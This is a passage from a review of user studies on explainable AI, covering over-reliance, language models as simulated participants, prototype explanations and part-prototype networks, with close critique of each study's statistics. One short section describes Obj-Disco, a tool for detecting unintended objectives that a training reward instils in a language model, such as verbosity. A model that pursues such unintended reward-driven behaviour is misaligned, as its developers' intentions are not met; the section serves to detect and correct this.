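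Participants saw two types of explanation from the AI, one for 12 meals and the other for the remaining 12, in either order. The example-based explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI had supposedly identified as similar. The other listed the ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised. Buçinca and colleagues call the ingredient list "deductive" because people apply general knowledge about ingredients to the meal. It therefore stands in for a rule-based explanation, although it contains no if-then rules.

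In the first experiment, a simulation task, 183 participants saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, a decision task, 102 participants answered the question themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw the AI's answer alone, and 65 saw the answer with both types of explanation in turn.

| | Simulation: examples | Simulation: ingredients | Decision: examples | Decision: ingredients |
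|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share preferring this version of the AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Participants' accuracy when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's output trusted and preferred it more with examples, while people who had to make decisions trusted and preferred it more with ingredient lists. Yet the people making decisions did better with examples when the AI was wrong (p = 0.01). Choosing an explanation by their preference would therefore have favored ingredient lists, which led to more over-reliance.

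Each question had two possible answers, so subtracting participants' accuracy from 100% gives the reliance rates. Over-reliance was 37% with examples and 52% with ingredients. When the AI was right, participants were correct 78% of the time with examples and 81% with ingredients, so under-reliance was 22% and 19%, and the difference was not significant. Weighting accuracy by how often the AI was right or wrong gives about 74% correct decisions with examples and 73% with ingredients. As in the worked example, a sizeable difference in over-reliance almost disappears in the average. Neither version achieved complementary performance, since the AI alone was right 75% of the time.

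The control groups show that most of the improvement came from the AI's advice. Participants without an AI were right 46% of the time, no better than chance. The AI's answer alone raised this to 68%, and adding explanations raised it to 74%. The last six points are less certain than the reported p-value of 0.02 implies. The degrees of freedom show that the test treated the 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent observations, although answers from the same person tend to be alike. Only 19 of those people were in the group without explanations. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and found the same main results.

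The examples reduced over-reliance compared with ingredient lists, but it is unclear whether they did so compared with the prediction alone, because Buçinca and colleagues do not report the prediction-only group's accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. The study also had no control condition with random examples. The researchers designed the explanations themselves, and these could make the AI's mistakes easy to see. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four "similar" meals made the confusion visible. A real model's nearest neighbours may look convincing even when its answer is wrong.

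In the simulation task, participants predicted the AI's answer correctly 64% of the time with both explanation types. This score is puzzling because they could see the true fat content. If the AI's answer was wrong only on its six error trials, they would have scored 75% by giving the true answer each time. The explanations evidently did not give participants a good idea of what the AI would do, and the identical averages did not reveal the 15-point difference in the decision task.

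Buçinca and colleagues think that effort explains the disagreement. In the simulation task, people had to work through the explanation, and they liked examples because these took less thought. In the decision task, they could skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer, and an ingredient list may have looked competent even to people who didn't read it closely. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways, including pay ($2 and $5) and whether participants saw the true fat content.

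A third study adds some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the simulation task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them pay attention to explanations they might otherwise have skipped. If so, think-aloud interviews, a standard way to study how people use software, can change the behaviour they are meant to reveal. Many of the eleven also said that examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with examples, the reverse of the online result.

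### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, which makes simulated participants attractive. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 multimodal language models, which can process both text and images, on adaptations of five published human studies. It prompted each model to act as a participant, calculated the model's average result under each type of explanation, and ranked the explanation types by those averages. It then compared this ranking with the human one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

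| Task in the human study | Human result, best first | Average correlation, 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Health professionals improve a diabetes classifier by editing its training data | Information on data and model together; data only; model only | 0.57 |
| People learn to make predictions about blood alcohol | Altered cases that reverse the outcome; causes; no explanation | 0.71 |
| People decide whether someone has a high income | AI with nearest neighbours; no AI; AI with feature importance | 0.67 |
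| People rate how likely they are to see a recommended film | Six conditions, with explanations based on similar viewers near the top | 0.76 |
| People say whether they would make changes to get a loan | Smaller changes before larger ones | 0.51 |

These averages are weaker evidence than they seem. Three conditions can be ranked in only six ways, and three of those correlate positively with the human ranking, so a model that ranked them at random would appear to agree half the time. In the income task, from a 2023 experiment by Valerie Chen and colleagues (covered in a later section), all 14 models had positive correlations. But nine of them scored exactly 0.5, meaning they put one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. That pair could be the most important one, which shows whether people do better with nearest neighbours than with no AI. Positive correlations for all 14 models are still more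 than chance would produce if the models were independent, but models trained on similar text are likely to share mistakes.

The income task also had no prediction-only condition. As Kenny and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison with the no-AI condition therefore measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation.

The clearest failure came when language models simulated the other half of Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which people identified professions from short biographies. The models did this so well on their own that advice could hardly help them. Kenny and colleagues moved the result to an appendix and based their main analysis of reliance on the income task. Their reason is sound, but they made the choice after seeing results, and preregistration is supposed to expose such choices. The problem may get worse as language models improve, because simulated participants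 who already know the answers reveal little about people who don't.

Each model had five attempts to improve the diabetes classifier by choosing which features and training cases to keep. Only five of the 14 models had a confidence interval entirely above zero, and two of the more capable ones, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, had correlations of −0.5. Kenny and colleagues had a language model label 420 of the fourth attempts. Just 40 improved on the best earlier result, 19 of them by a single case out of 116. In 88 attempts, the model's reasoning contradicted figures or rules it had been given. These results only weakly support using simulated developers to test explanations. Neither the human study nor the adaptation showed anyone influential examples.

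Kenny and colleagues also explain when a language model should rank two explanations in the same order as people do. Suppose that people score 70% with one explanation and 64% with the other. If the model scores 20 points higher than people with both, its scores are 90% and 84%, and the order is the same. If it scores 20 points higher with the first and 27 higher with the second, the order reverses. In general, the order stays the same if the model's two errors differ by less than the two human scores do. The results fit this account, since the models reproduced larger human differences more often (a correlation of 0.54 over 26 comparisons, many of which share conditions). So language models are least reliable when two explanations have similar effects, which is also when a human experiment needs the most participants.

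Running a model more often doesn't remove this problem. With 100 simulated responses per condition, the models reproduced about 93% of the pairwise orderings from their own full results, but this figure measures their self-consistency, not their agreement with people. Repeated answers from one model also don't reproduce the differences between a hurried recipient and a careful one. Kenny and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to human studies. A research team with ten possible displays and money to test three could use it to help choose the three, then measure over-reliance and under-reliance with people.

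## Do prototypes and criticisms help people understand data or predict a model?

In studies, people seem to learn about data from well-chosen examples, but the evidence that prototypes help them predict a model's output is much weaker. Someone who has studied a few typical scam emails may become good at recognising scams and still not know which emails a particular filter will catch.

### Sorting recipes

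Kim, Rudin and Shah (2014), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, introduced a method that divides a dataset into clusters and describes each one by a prototype and a few important features. In a collection of recipes, one cluster was chilli. Its prototype was a "Generic Chili Recipe", and its important ingredients were beer, chilli powder and tomato.

The method assumes that cases in a cluster mostly copy the prototype on the important features and vary freely on the rest. For feature $j$ in cluster $s$, each possible value $v$ has the weight

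$$g(v) = \lambda\,\bigl(1 + c\cdot \mathbb{1}[\,\omega_{sj}=1 \text{ and } p_{sj}=v\,]\bigr).$$

Here $p_{sj}$ is the prototype's value for the feature, and $\omega_{sj}$ is 1 if the feature is important and 0 if not. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when both conditions hold, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. One of the paper's illustrations uses $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 50$. With these values, if the chilli prototype contains tomato and tomato is important, "tomato" has a weight of 51 and "no tomato" a weight of 1. Before it is fitted to the data, the model therefore assigns a 51/52 chance (98%) that a chilli recipe contains tomato. If tomato is unimportant, the weights are equal and the chance is 50%. The algorithm uses repeated random sampling to search for clusters, prototypes and important features that together fit the data well.

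In the experiment, 24 people each read the ingredients of 16 recipes, without names or instructions, and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters. For eight of the recipes, participants saw the ingredients of each cluster's prototype. For the other eight, they saw each cluster's top ingredients according to latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method that describes a cluster by how probable each ingredient is. Both lists were the same length, and half of the participants started with the prototypes and half with the top ingredients.

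Participants gave 384 answers and were right 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with top ingredients. Guessing would have been right between 17% and 25% of the time. They took about 32 seconds per question, with no significant difference between the displays. Their questionnaire answers showed no significant preference for either display, and Kim, Rudin and Shah infer that participants didn't realise they had done better with the prototypes.

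The published chi-squared value of 12.15 matches a test comparing 165 and 137 correct answers out of 192 each, so the test appears to treat all 384 answers as independent. The answers came from only 24 people, so the exact p-value is doubtful. But a gap of 28 correct answers is large, and differences in cooking knowledge between people can't explain it because each person used both displays.

Both displays were lists of ingredients, so the prototypes' advantage probably came from which ingredients appeared together. The ingredients in a real recipe combine to make a dish, but the most probable ingredients in a cluster may never all appear in one recipe, because latent Dirichlet allocation treats them as independent within the cluster. The experiment had no control that showed a recipe picked at random from each cluster, so any real chilli recipe might have worked as well as the prototype.

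The experiment tests understanding of clusters in data, not of a classifier's decisions. Two people, including the paper's first author, had labelled the recipes by hand and agreed on every one. Both algorithms put every recipe in the cluster that matched its label. Participants who knew about food could therefore answer correctly without learning anything about the algorithms, and there were no algorithmic errors for them to predict.

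### Do criticisms add anything?

The pilot study of MMD-critic tested whether people learn more when they also see criticisms, the cases that the prototypes represent badly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo showed participants six groups of photographs of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked them which group a new photograph belonged to. The study compared four displays: a hundred photographs of each kind of animal, a small random sample, prototypes alone, and prototypes with criticisms. The three smaller displays had the same number of photographs, so criticisms replaced some of the prototypes.

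| Display | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Minutes per question (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred photographs of each kind | 56% (33) | 1.86 (0.67) |
| Random sample | 55% (38) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| Prototypes | 75% (41) | 1.04 (0.28) |
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 (0.80) |

The differences look large, but they come from only four participants, all men, who each answered 18 questions after three practice questions. The researchers' own slides list three participants. Jitkrittum, whose journal-club slides reproduce the paper's account of the pilot, includes the number of participants among his open questions.

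If the questions were divided evenly, each display received about 18 answers, and adding criticisms to prototypes produced about two more correct ones. That difference could easily arise by chance. People also took about 20 seconds longer per question when criticisms were added. The gap between the random sample and the prototypes with criticisms is about six correct answers, which is harder to attribute to chance, although one confused participant could account for much of it.

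Although this pilot was small, its random sample provides some evidence that selecting the photographs helped, not just seeing a few of them. The display with a hundred photographs of each kind gave people the most information, but they did no better with it than with the small random sample and took longer. One participant wrote that prototypes and criticisms helped him avoid the confusion of looking for hidden patterns in a mass of images.

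But the random sample is a control for the whole display, not for the criticisms alone. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer objected that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. To test this, researchers would have to keep the prototypes and replace the criticisms with other photographs. Photographs drawn at random from the whole group would mostly be ordinary, so using them would test whether criticisms need to be unusual. Another reviewer wanted comparisons with existing methods for finding outliers, which would test whether MMD-critic picks unusual cases better than simpler methods do.

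Kim, Khanna and Koyejo planned a larger study and listed a comparison with outlier methods as future work. The later experiments described below don't resolve either objection because none of them used criticisms.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two kinds of simulation task to test whether prototypes help people predict a model. In forward simulation, a participant predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input. For example, she might see that the spam filter sent the parcel email to the spam folder, then predict where it would send the same email without the link. Researchers still use this distinction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for instance, uses counterfactual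 simulation to evaluate language models' explanations of their own answers.

Hase and Bansal designed their tests to remove some easy ways of scoring well. Many explanations include the model's output, so explaining a test input can reveal the output people are asked to predict. In the forward test, they explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. They also balanced the inputs the model got right with those it got wrong, so that nobody could succeed by working out the correct label. And they measured how well people predicted the model's outputs before seeing any explanations.

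In the forward test, participants first saw 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's outputs. They then predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the first 16. Next, they saw the first 16 again, this time with explanations, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds measured the explanations' effect.

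One model judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive, and another judged from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal compared five explanations:

- LIME lists a few features of the input with weights, which come from a simple approximation of the model near that input.
- Anchor gives a rule under which the model will very probably give the same output.
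- The decision-boundary explanation gives a series of edits that reverses the output.
- The prototype explanation gives the most similar prototype.
- The composite combines the other four.

The prototypes belong to a neural network that Hase and Bansal built for the purpose. It converts an input $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$ and scores each class $c$ by its closest prototype:

$$f(x)_c = \max_{k}\; e^{-\lVert g(x) - p_k\rVert^2},$$

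where the $p_k$ are the prototypes of that class. If a review has a squared distance of 0.5 from the nearest positive prototype and 1.2 from the nearest negative one, the scores are 0.61 and 0.30, and the network calls the review positive.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten returned for another test, which after three exclusions left 39 tests and about 2,170 responses. Before the explanations, participants predicted the model's output correctly 70% of the time in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test. The table gives the change in percentage points with its 95% margin. The last two columns regroup results from the same experiment by type of data.

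| Explanation | Forward | Counterfactual | Film reviews | Income table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Prototype | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

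Hase and Bansal conclude that prototypes help with counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032), but prototypes had no detectable effect in forward simulation (p = 0.566). No other explanation had a significant effect on either type of test.

A plausible reason for this difference is that participants in the counterfactual test have a prototype for the input being edited, so they can judge whether the edit makes the input less like that prototype. In the forward test, they have to generalise from what they have seen. The film-review network had 40 prototypes for each of its two classes, and 16 explained reviews can show at most 16 of those 80.

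However, the positive result is fragile. The forward and counterfactual columns contain ten comparisons, so a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.005. Scores on the counterfactual test rose for all five explanations, by 6 points on average, while the average change on the forward test was close to zero. Participants answered the same counterfactual questions twice, so practice may have produced part of the gain. A control group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much.

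The results don't show that prototypes are better than the alternatives either. Their counterfactual gain is about 4 points larger than LIME's, but the margin of error on that difference is roughly 14 points if the two estimates are independent. The 12-point difference between the prototypes' counterfactual and forward results is also within its margin of error, which is about 13 points.

The prototype display also included scores alongside the example. It showed the predicted class's score and up to six feature scores, which indicated which words or personal details mattered to the match, so it is unclear whether people used the prototype, the scores or both. The prototype explanations come from their own network, while LIME, Anchor and the decision-boundary method can explain any model. The methods may therefore have been tested on different models, and some models are easier to predict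 than others.

### Selected examples against random ones

*PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) included a random-example control in a simulation task. Its network, ProtoTEx, decides whether a sentence from a news article contains propaganda by comparing the sentence with 20 learned lists of numbers. Das and colleagues call these lists prototypes, although they aren't actual cases. To explain a decision, the researchers take the five lists that most influenced the decision and show the training sentence closest to each. The network performed about as well as a similar one without prototypes.

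Participants, recruited on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw a sentence alongside either these five examples or five random training sentences, and predicted whether the network would classify the sentence as propaganda. They could answer "definitely", "probably", "probably not" or "definitely not", or say they had no idea.

| | ProtoTEx examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
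| Correct prediction | 50% | 43.3% |
| No idea | 8% | 23.3% |
| Correct, of those who made a prediction | about 54% | about 56% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. Among people who made a prediction, those given random examples did slightly better than those given ProtoTEx examples. The ProtoTEx examples made people more willing to answer, and some of the extra answers were right. This changes the interpretation of Das and colleagues' claim that the examples help people predict the network.

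Das and colleagues put the score for guessing at 40%, because two of the five possible answers count as correct for any sentence. This assumes that guessers choose "no idea" a fifth of the time. The network had called half of the test sentences propaganda, so a person who tossed a coin and never chose "no idea" would score 50%, the same as participants who saw the ProtoTEx examples.

The paper has no significance test for the difference between 50% and 43.3%. It reports 540 responses to 20 sentences across its two user tasks, but not how many came from each condition of the simulation task. Even if all 540 responses had been split equally between these two conditions, the difference would not be significant (p ≈ 0.12). The real groups must have been smaller, and repeated answers about the same 20 sentences provide less information than answers about 540 different ones would.

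With the ProtoTEx examples, participants correctly predicted the network's output 57% of the time when the network was right and 43% of the time when it was wrong. They may have been judging only whether the sentence was propaganda. A person who judged this correctly 57% of the time and assumed the network agreed would get the same two scores. In the paper's other task, people without examples recognised propaganda 59% of the time.

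That other task tested whether the examples helped people recognise propaganda themselves. Accuracy was 59% without examples and 44% with random ones. Comparing selected examples only with random ones can therefore be misleading, because if random examples confuse people, selected examples can beat them and still be worse than no examples.

When participants saw both the network's prediction and the ProtoTEx examples, they were right 84% of the time when the prediction was right and only 26% when it was wrong, even though the researchers had told them that the network was wrong half the time. Das and colleagues resampled the responses and estimated that people would score 67% with a network that is right 75% of the time, better than people alone but worse than the network. The study had no prediction-only condition, so it is impossible to tell how much the examples contributed.

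### Recognising what a language model learned

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, used examples to show how a language model changes during training. Developers often train such a model with a reward, a number that is higher for responses they want. The reward may come from another model, and it can encourage behaviour that nobody intended, such as long-windedness. The paper introduces a method called Obj-Disco, which uses short phrases, such as "increase response length and verbosity", to describe what the reward encourages. Developers could use the method to find and correct an unwanted objective.

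Obj-Disco illustrates each phrase with selected examples. An example consists of a prompt and the model's responses to it at several stages of training. The algorithm chooses a set $E$ of examples with a high value of

$$F(E) = (1-\lambda)\sum_{\xi \in E} e^{-\sum_t (u_t(\xi) - f^*(t))^2} \;+\; \lambda \sum_j \sqrt{|E \cap P_j|}.$$

The first part favours examples that follow the overall trend. Here $u_t(\xi)$ is how strongly the response for example $\xi$ shows the behaviour at stage $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $f^*(t)$ is the trend across all prompts. If the trend rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, an example with exactly these scores contributes 1, while one that stays at 0.5 contributes about 0.84. The second part favours variety. Each $P_j$ is a group of prompts on similar subjects, so four examples from four groups contribute 4, but four from the same group contribute √4 = 2. The constant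 $\lambda$ is 0.5. With numbers like these, the algorithm picks the best example from each group before it picks a second from any.

To test the examples, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin recruited 20 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who made 400 judgments. Each time, they saw four examples, selected by the algorithm or picked at random, and chose which of four phrases described the change in the model's responses. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 39.9% of the time with selected examples and 25.5% with random ones.

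The paper compares each result with guessing (p < 0.001 for selected examples and p = 0.462 for random ones), but not with each other. Comparing them directly would give p ≈ 0.002 for 200 independent judgments per condition. Each person made about 20 judgments, so they were not independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker. This is still the clearest advantage for selected over random examples among the experiments in this section.

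The design may have exaggerated the advantage. A language model wrote the three wrong phrases after reading the examples participants saw. If four random examples did not show the intended trend, a "wrong" phrase could describe them better than the "right" one, and an attentive participant would lose a point for choosing it. Writing the wrong phrases without reference to the examples would have avoided this.

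Even with selected examples, people chose the wrong phrase 60% of the time, so a developer couldn't rely on four examples to identify an unknown objective. Participants also only had to recognise a general trend, not predict how the model would respond to a new prompt, so the task is closer to sorting recipes than to either kind of simulation.

### The case for prototypes in tables

In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue that researchers neglect prototypes for tabular data, such as loan applications and medical records. Most explanations of models that use such data score the importance of each feature, and a person without training may struggle to combine dozens of scores. Karolczak and Stefanowski draw on psychological theories that people classify things quickly and with little effort by comparing them with typical cases. They also argue that prototypes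 show what real cases look like, whereas feature scores show what matters to the model and edits that reverse a prediction show where its decision changes.

Whole rows of a table make poor prototypes when there are hundreds of columns, because people have to read them one value at a time. Karolczak and Stefanowski therefore prefer "prototypical parts", which are combinations of a few features with limited ranges. Their example for a model of house prices is a house of at least 250 square metres, no more than two kilometres from the centre and built in 2020 or later. A person can understand this as a single idea, "luxury property".

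They admit, however, that the claimed cognitive benefits "remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings". The recipe experiment provides some evidence from a calm setting, but it was about clusters, and the simulation results are less favourable. The most direct comparison available here, Hase and Bansal's income task with tabular data, does not favour prototypes. Participants' predictions improved by 1.7 points with prototypes and 11.3 with LIME, the kind of method that Karolczak and Stefanowski consider too demanding for ordinary users. The difference between the two is not significant, and the participants, students with a background in computing or statistics, may cope with weights better than most people.

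Karolczak and Stefanowski also expect prototypes to make people more critical. They argue that a person should examine a prediction more carefully if the model's prototype doesn't match her own idea of a typical case. The ProtoTEx participants don't seem to have reacted this way, since they were right only 26% of the time when they saw a wrong prediction with its examples. The sentences they judged may have been hard for people too, and were text rather than tables, but a mismatch should have helped when the prediction was wrong.

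Prototypical parts are difficult to test directly because, as Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge, no generally applicable method yet exists for finding them in tabular data. The luxury-property example also looks more like a rule than a case, so evidence about showing people real cases may not apply to it. The Bayesian Case Model offers a compromise by presenting a real recipe with its few important ingredients marked. Kim, Rudin and Shah left the marks out of their experiment and showed participants only the plain list of ingredients, so they did not test whether the marks help.

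## Do people see the resemblances that part-prototype networks rely on?

A part-prototype network explains its classification of an image by showing patches of the image beside the training patches they matched. Each pairing implies that the two patches look alike, and it helps only if a person can see the resemblance and use it.

This can go wrong in three ways. The training patch may show nothing recognisable, only some leaves behind a bird. It may show a bird's head but be matched to a part of the new photograph that looks nothing like a head. Or all the matches may look convincing even when the prediction is wrong, so a person has no reason to reject it. End users most need help with wrong predictions, but only one of the studies below asked people to tell wrong predictions from right ones.

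### Is the prototype recognisable?

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, compared six part-prototype networks. They trained each on photographs of 200 bird species, 196 car models and seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. As a baseline they added ACE, which groups image patches that a network represents in similar ways but doesn't classify images itself.

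Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two photographs, each with a marked patch from a different method, and picked the better patch. A good patch covered only identifying parts of the animal or car. In a second version, workers could also answer "both" or "none", which gives the share of patches they found acceptable as well as a ranking. Workers had to judge seven practice pairs correctly before taking part, and two of every ten pairs were checks with known answers.

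The table gives the results of the second version, along with two further tests that come up below.

| Method | Acceptable prototypes | Acceptable matches | Network's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| ACE | 53% | 31% | not tested |
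| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |

Workers accepted nearly all prototypes from TesNet and ProtoTree, but only about two-thirds of ProtoPNet's. The standard was modest, since a worker only had to see that a patch showed a bird's head, not identify the species.

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could identify a class from its prototypes. In their "Guess who?" game, 15 people saw prototypes from ProtoPNet or ProtoTree and chose from ten everyday classes, such as toaster, mosque and snowmobile. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree.

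ProtoTree did badly here because it classifies with a decision tree, checking at each step whether one prototype is present in the image, and many of the prototypes on the way to a class come from other classes. On the path to "snowmobile", the prototypes suggested an aeroplane until the last one, which had snow in it. People can therefore recognise a patch easily and still learn little about the class from it. ProtoPNet's 98% is less impressive than it looks, because some of its prototypes contained the whole object and classes such as toaster and mosque are easy to tell apart.

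The same 15 people also said whether each prototype was useful for identifying its class. They unanimously called only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's useful, and Sinhamahapatra and colleagues conclude that many prototypes don't help people. But unanimity is a very strict criterion, so these figures are compatible with fairly high average approval. If each of 15 people independently had a 90% chance of calling a prototype useful, all of them would do so only about 21% of the time. Answers to a question about redundancy were even harder to interpret, because people often marked irrelevant prototypes as "not redundant".

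### Is the match convincing?

For their second test, Davoodi and colleagues took the prototypes that mattered most to the classification and showed each one next to the part of a new photograph that had matched it. Workers saw two such pairs at a time and said whether the marked regions showed the same thing in one pair, both or neither.

People accepted at most 43% of any network's matches. ProtoTree had the largest drop, from 90% acceptable prototypes to 35% acceptable matches, so clear prototypes don't guarantee that people will see the resemblance. The study had no control with randomly paired patches to show how many matches people accept by default. ACE's pairs were two patches from the same group, and people accepted 31% of them, about the same share as for ProtoPool. This roughly suggests how little the networks' training did to produce matches that look similar to people.

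The ranking of the networks also depends on what people are asked. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) reports that ProtoPool's developers found that users often considered its prototypes more distinctive than ProtoTree's. When Davoodi and colleagues had workers choose between these two networks, the workers favoured ProtoTree's prototypes in 64% of choices, but ProtoPool's matches in 60%.

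Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, had already compared people's judgements of similarity with the scores that networks compute. (The first author, Sunnie Kim, is not the Kim of MMD-critic.) HIVE is a set of tests for visual explanations, and the researchers ran 19 studies with it, each on 50 Mechanical Turk workers, for a total of 950. They tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on the 200 bird species. They also tested two methods that explain a prediction with a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the important regions of an image. Participants who saw prototypes rated how similar each one was to the image region the network had matched it with.

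For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, which is practically no relationship. The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. Its scores are not comparable across images, so Kim and colleagues used rank correlations, which were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. The p-values (0.49 and 0.12) match a sample of only ten data points, perhaps one for each of the ten prototypes in an explanation. Kim and colleagues treat the lack of a significant *negative* correlation as a sign of a gap between people's judgments and the network's, which makes sense if they numbered the closest match 1 and the most distant 10. In that case, −0.52 suggests that people partly agreed with ProtoPNet, but ten points are too few to be sure.

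Davoodi and colleagues have several objections to HIVE:

- It tested only two part-prototype networks, on one dataset.
- It asked for fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each point on the scale means.
- It marked patches with rectangles, which can cover much more of the image than the region that actually matched.
- It hid the networks' similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, so people did not see the evidence as the network combines it.

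The objections to ratings and rectangles matter for the low correlations, because inconsistent ratings push any correlation towards zero. But when Davoodi and colleagues replaced the ratings with simple choices and the rectangles with close outlines, people still rejected most of the matches, so the finding doesn't seem to come from HIVE's design.

A study of electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, had much better results. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) describe a network that learns prototypes from unlabelled ECGs and assigns them to diagnoses afterwards. They compared it with the usual kind of network, which learns its prototypes from labelled ECGs. Seven final-year medical students judged 20 cases without knowing which network had produced the explanations. They said whether each prototype was a good example of the diagnosis and whether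 it convincingly matched the patient's ECG.

| | ProtoSSL | Usual training | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% | 25 points (14 to 36) |
| Convincing match | 82.9% | 67.9% | 15 points (5 to 25) |

All seven students preferred ProtoSSL on both questions, which gives a p-value of 0.0156 for each comparison, the lowest the test can give with seven people. The direction of the result is therefore fairly secure for these students, but the size of the difference isn't. The network with the less popular prototypes classified the same dataset slightly better (0.900 against 0.881, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so a network can evidently classify well using prototypes that people consider poor examples.

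It would be a mistake to conclude that likeness is easier to see in ECGs than in birds. The students had formal training in reading ECGs, and Song and colleagues used only cases that both networks had classified correctly. The prototype and the patient's ECG therefore shared a diagnosis every time, and a student who recognised the diagnosis in both might call that a match. The study also had no random-example control. A randomly picked ECG with the right diagnosis might have done nearly as well. (A later section covers what clinicians decide when they see such examples.)

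*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses generated pictures instead of training patches when privacy rules prevent anyone from looking at the original data. It adjusts the prompts of an image generator until the pictures strongly activate one of the classifier's internal features and barely activate the others. Strictly speaking, these are not example-based explanations, because the pictures aren't cases from the data.

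Borycki and colleagues argue that these pictures are clearer than cropped patches, which often include irrelevant background. Their argument is about whether people can recognise a prototype, not whether it convincingly matches anything. The clarity may also come more from the generator than from the classifier. The prompts start from the class names, and a penalty keeps them close to that starting point, so the pictures are likely to be recognisable whatever the classifier responds to. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) proposes automatic scores for prototypes but leaves coherence, or how well an explanation fits what people already know and believe, to user studies, although an explanation can fit people's beliefs well even when the prediction is wrong.

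### Can people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

Of these studies, only HIVE addressed this question. In its agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. In its distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the species names in both tasks, so participants had to use the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds. The two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet, are included for comparison.

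| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference | Correct class picked from four, network right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points | 54.5% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points | 45.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points | 71.2% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points | 33.8% |

People who saw ProtoTree's explanations believed its wrong predictions almost as often as its right ones. Their overall accuracy was 53.6%, which is not significantly better than guessing. ProtoPNet's explanations contained some useful information, since people believed its right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, but they still believed more than half of the wrong ones.

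Kim and colleagues attribute these beliefs to confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to assume the prediction is right. This may be true, but the study can't establish it without a condition in which people see no explanation. Kim and colleagues left that condition out because, with the names hidden, participants would have had no basis for their answers. That is a good reason in the distinction task, where they would score 25% by guessing. In the agreement task, though, people might believe most predictions even without an explanation, because they expect computers to be right. For ProtoPNet, the 53.6% could also differ from 50% by chance alone, so participants may have been guessing about its wrong predictions rather than being persuaded by the explanations.

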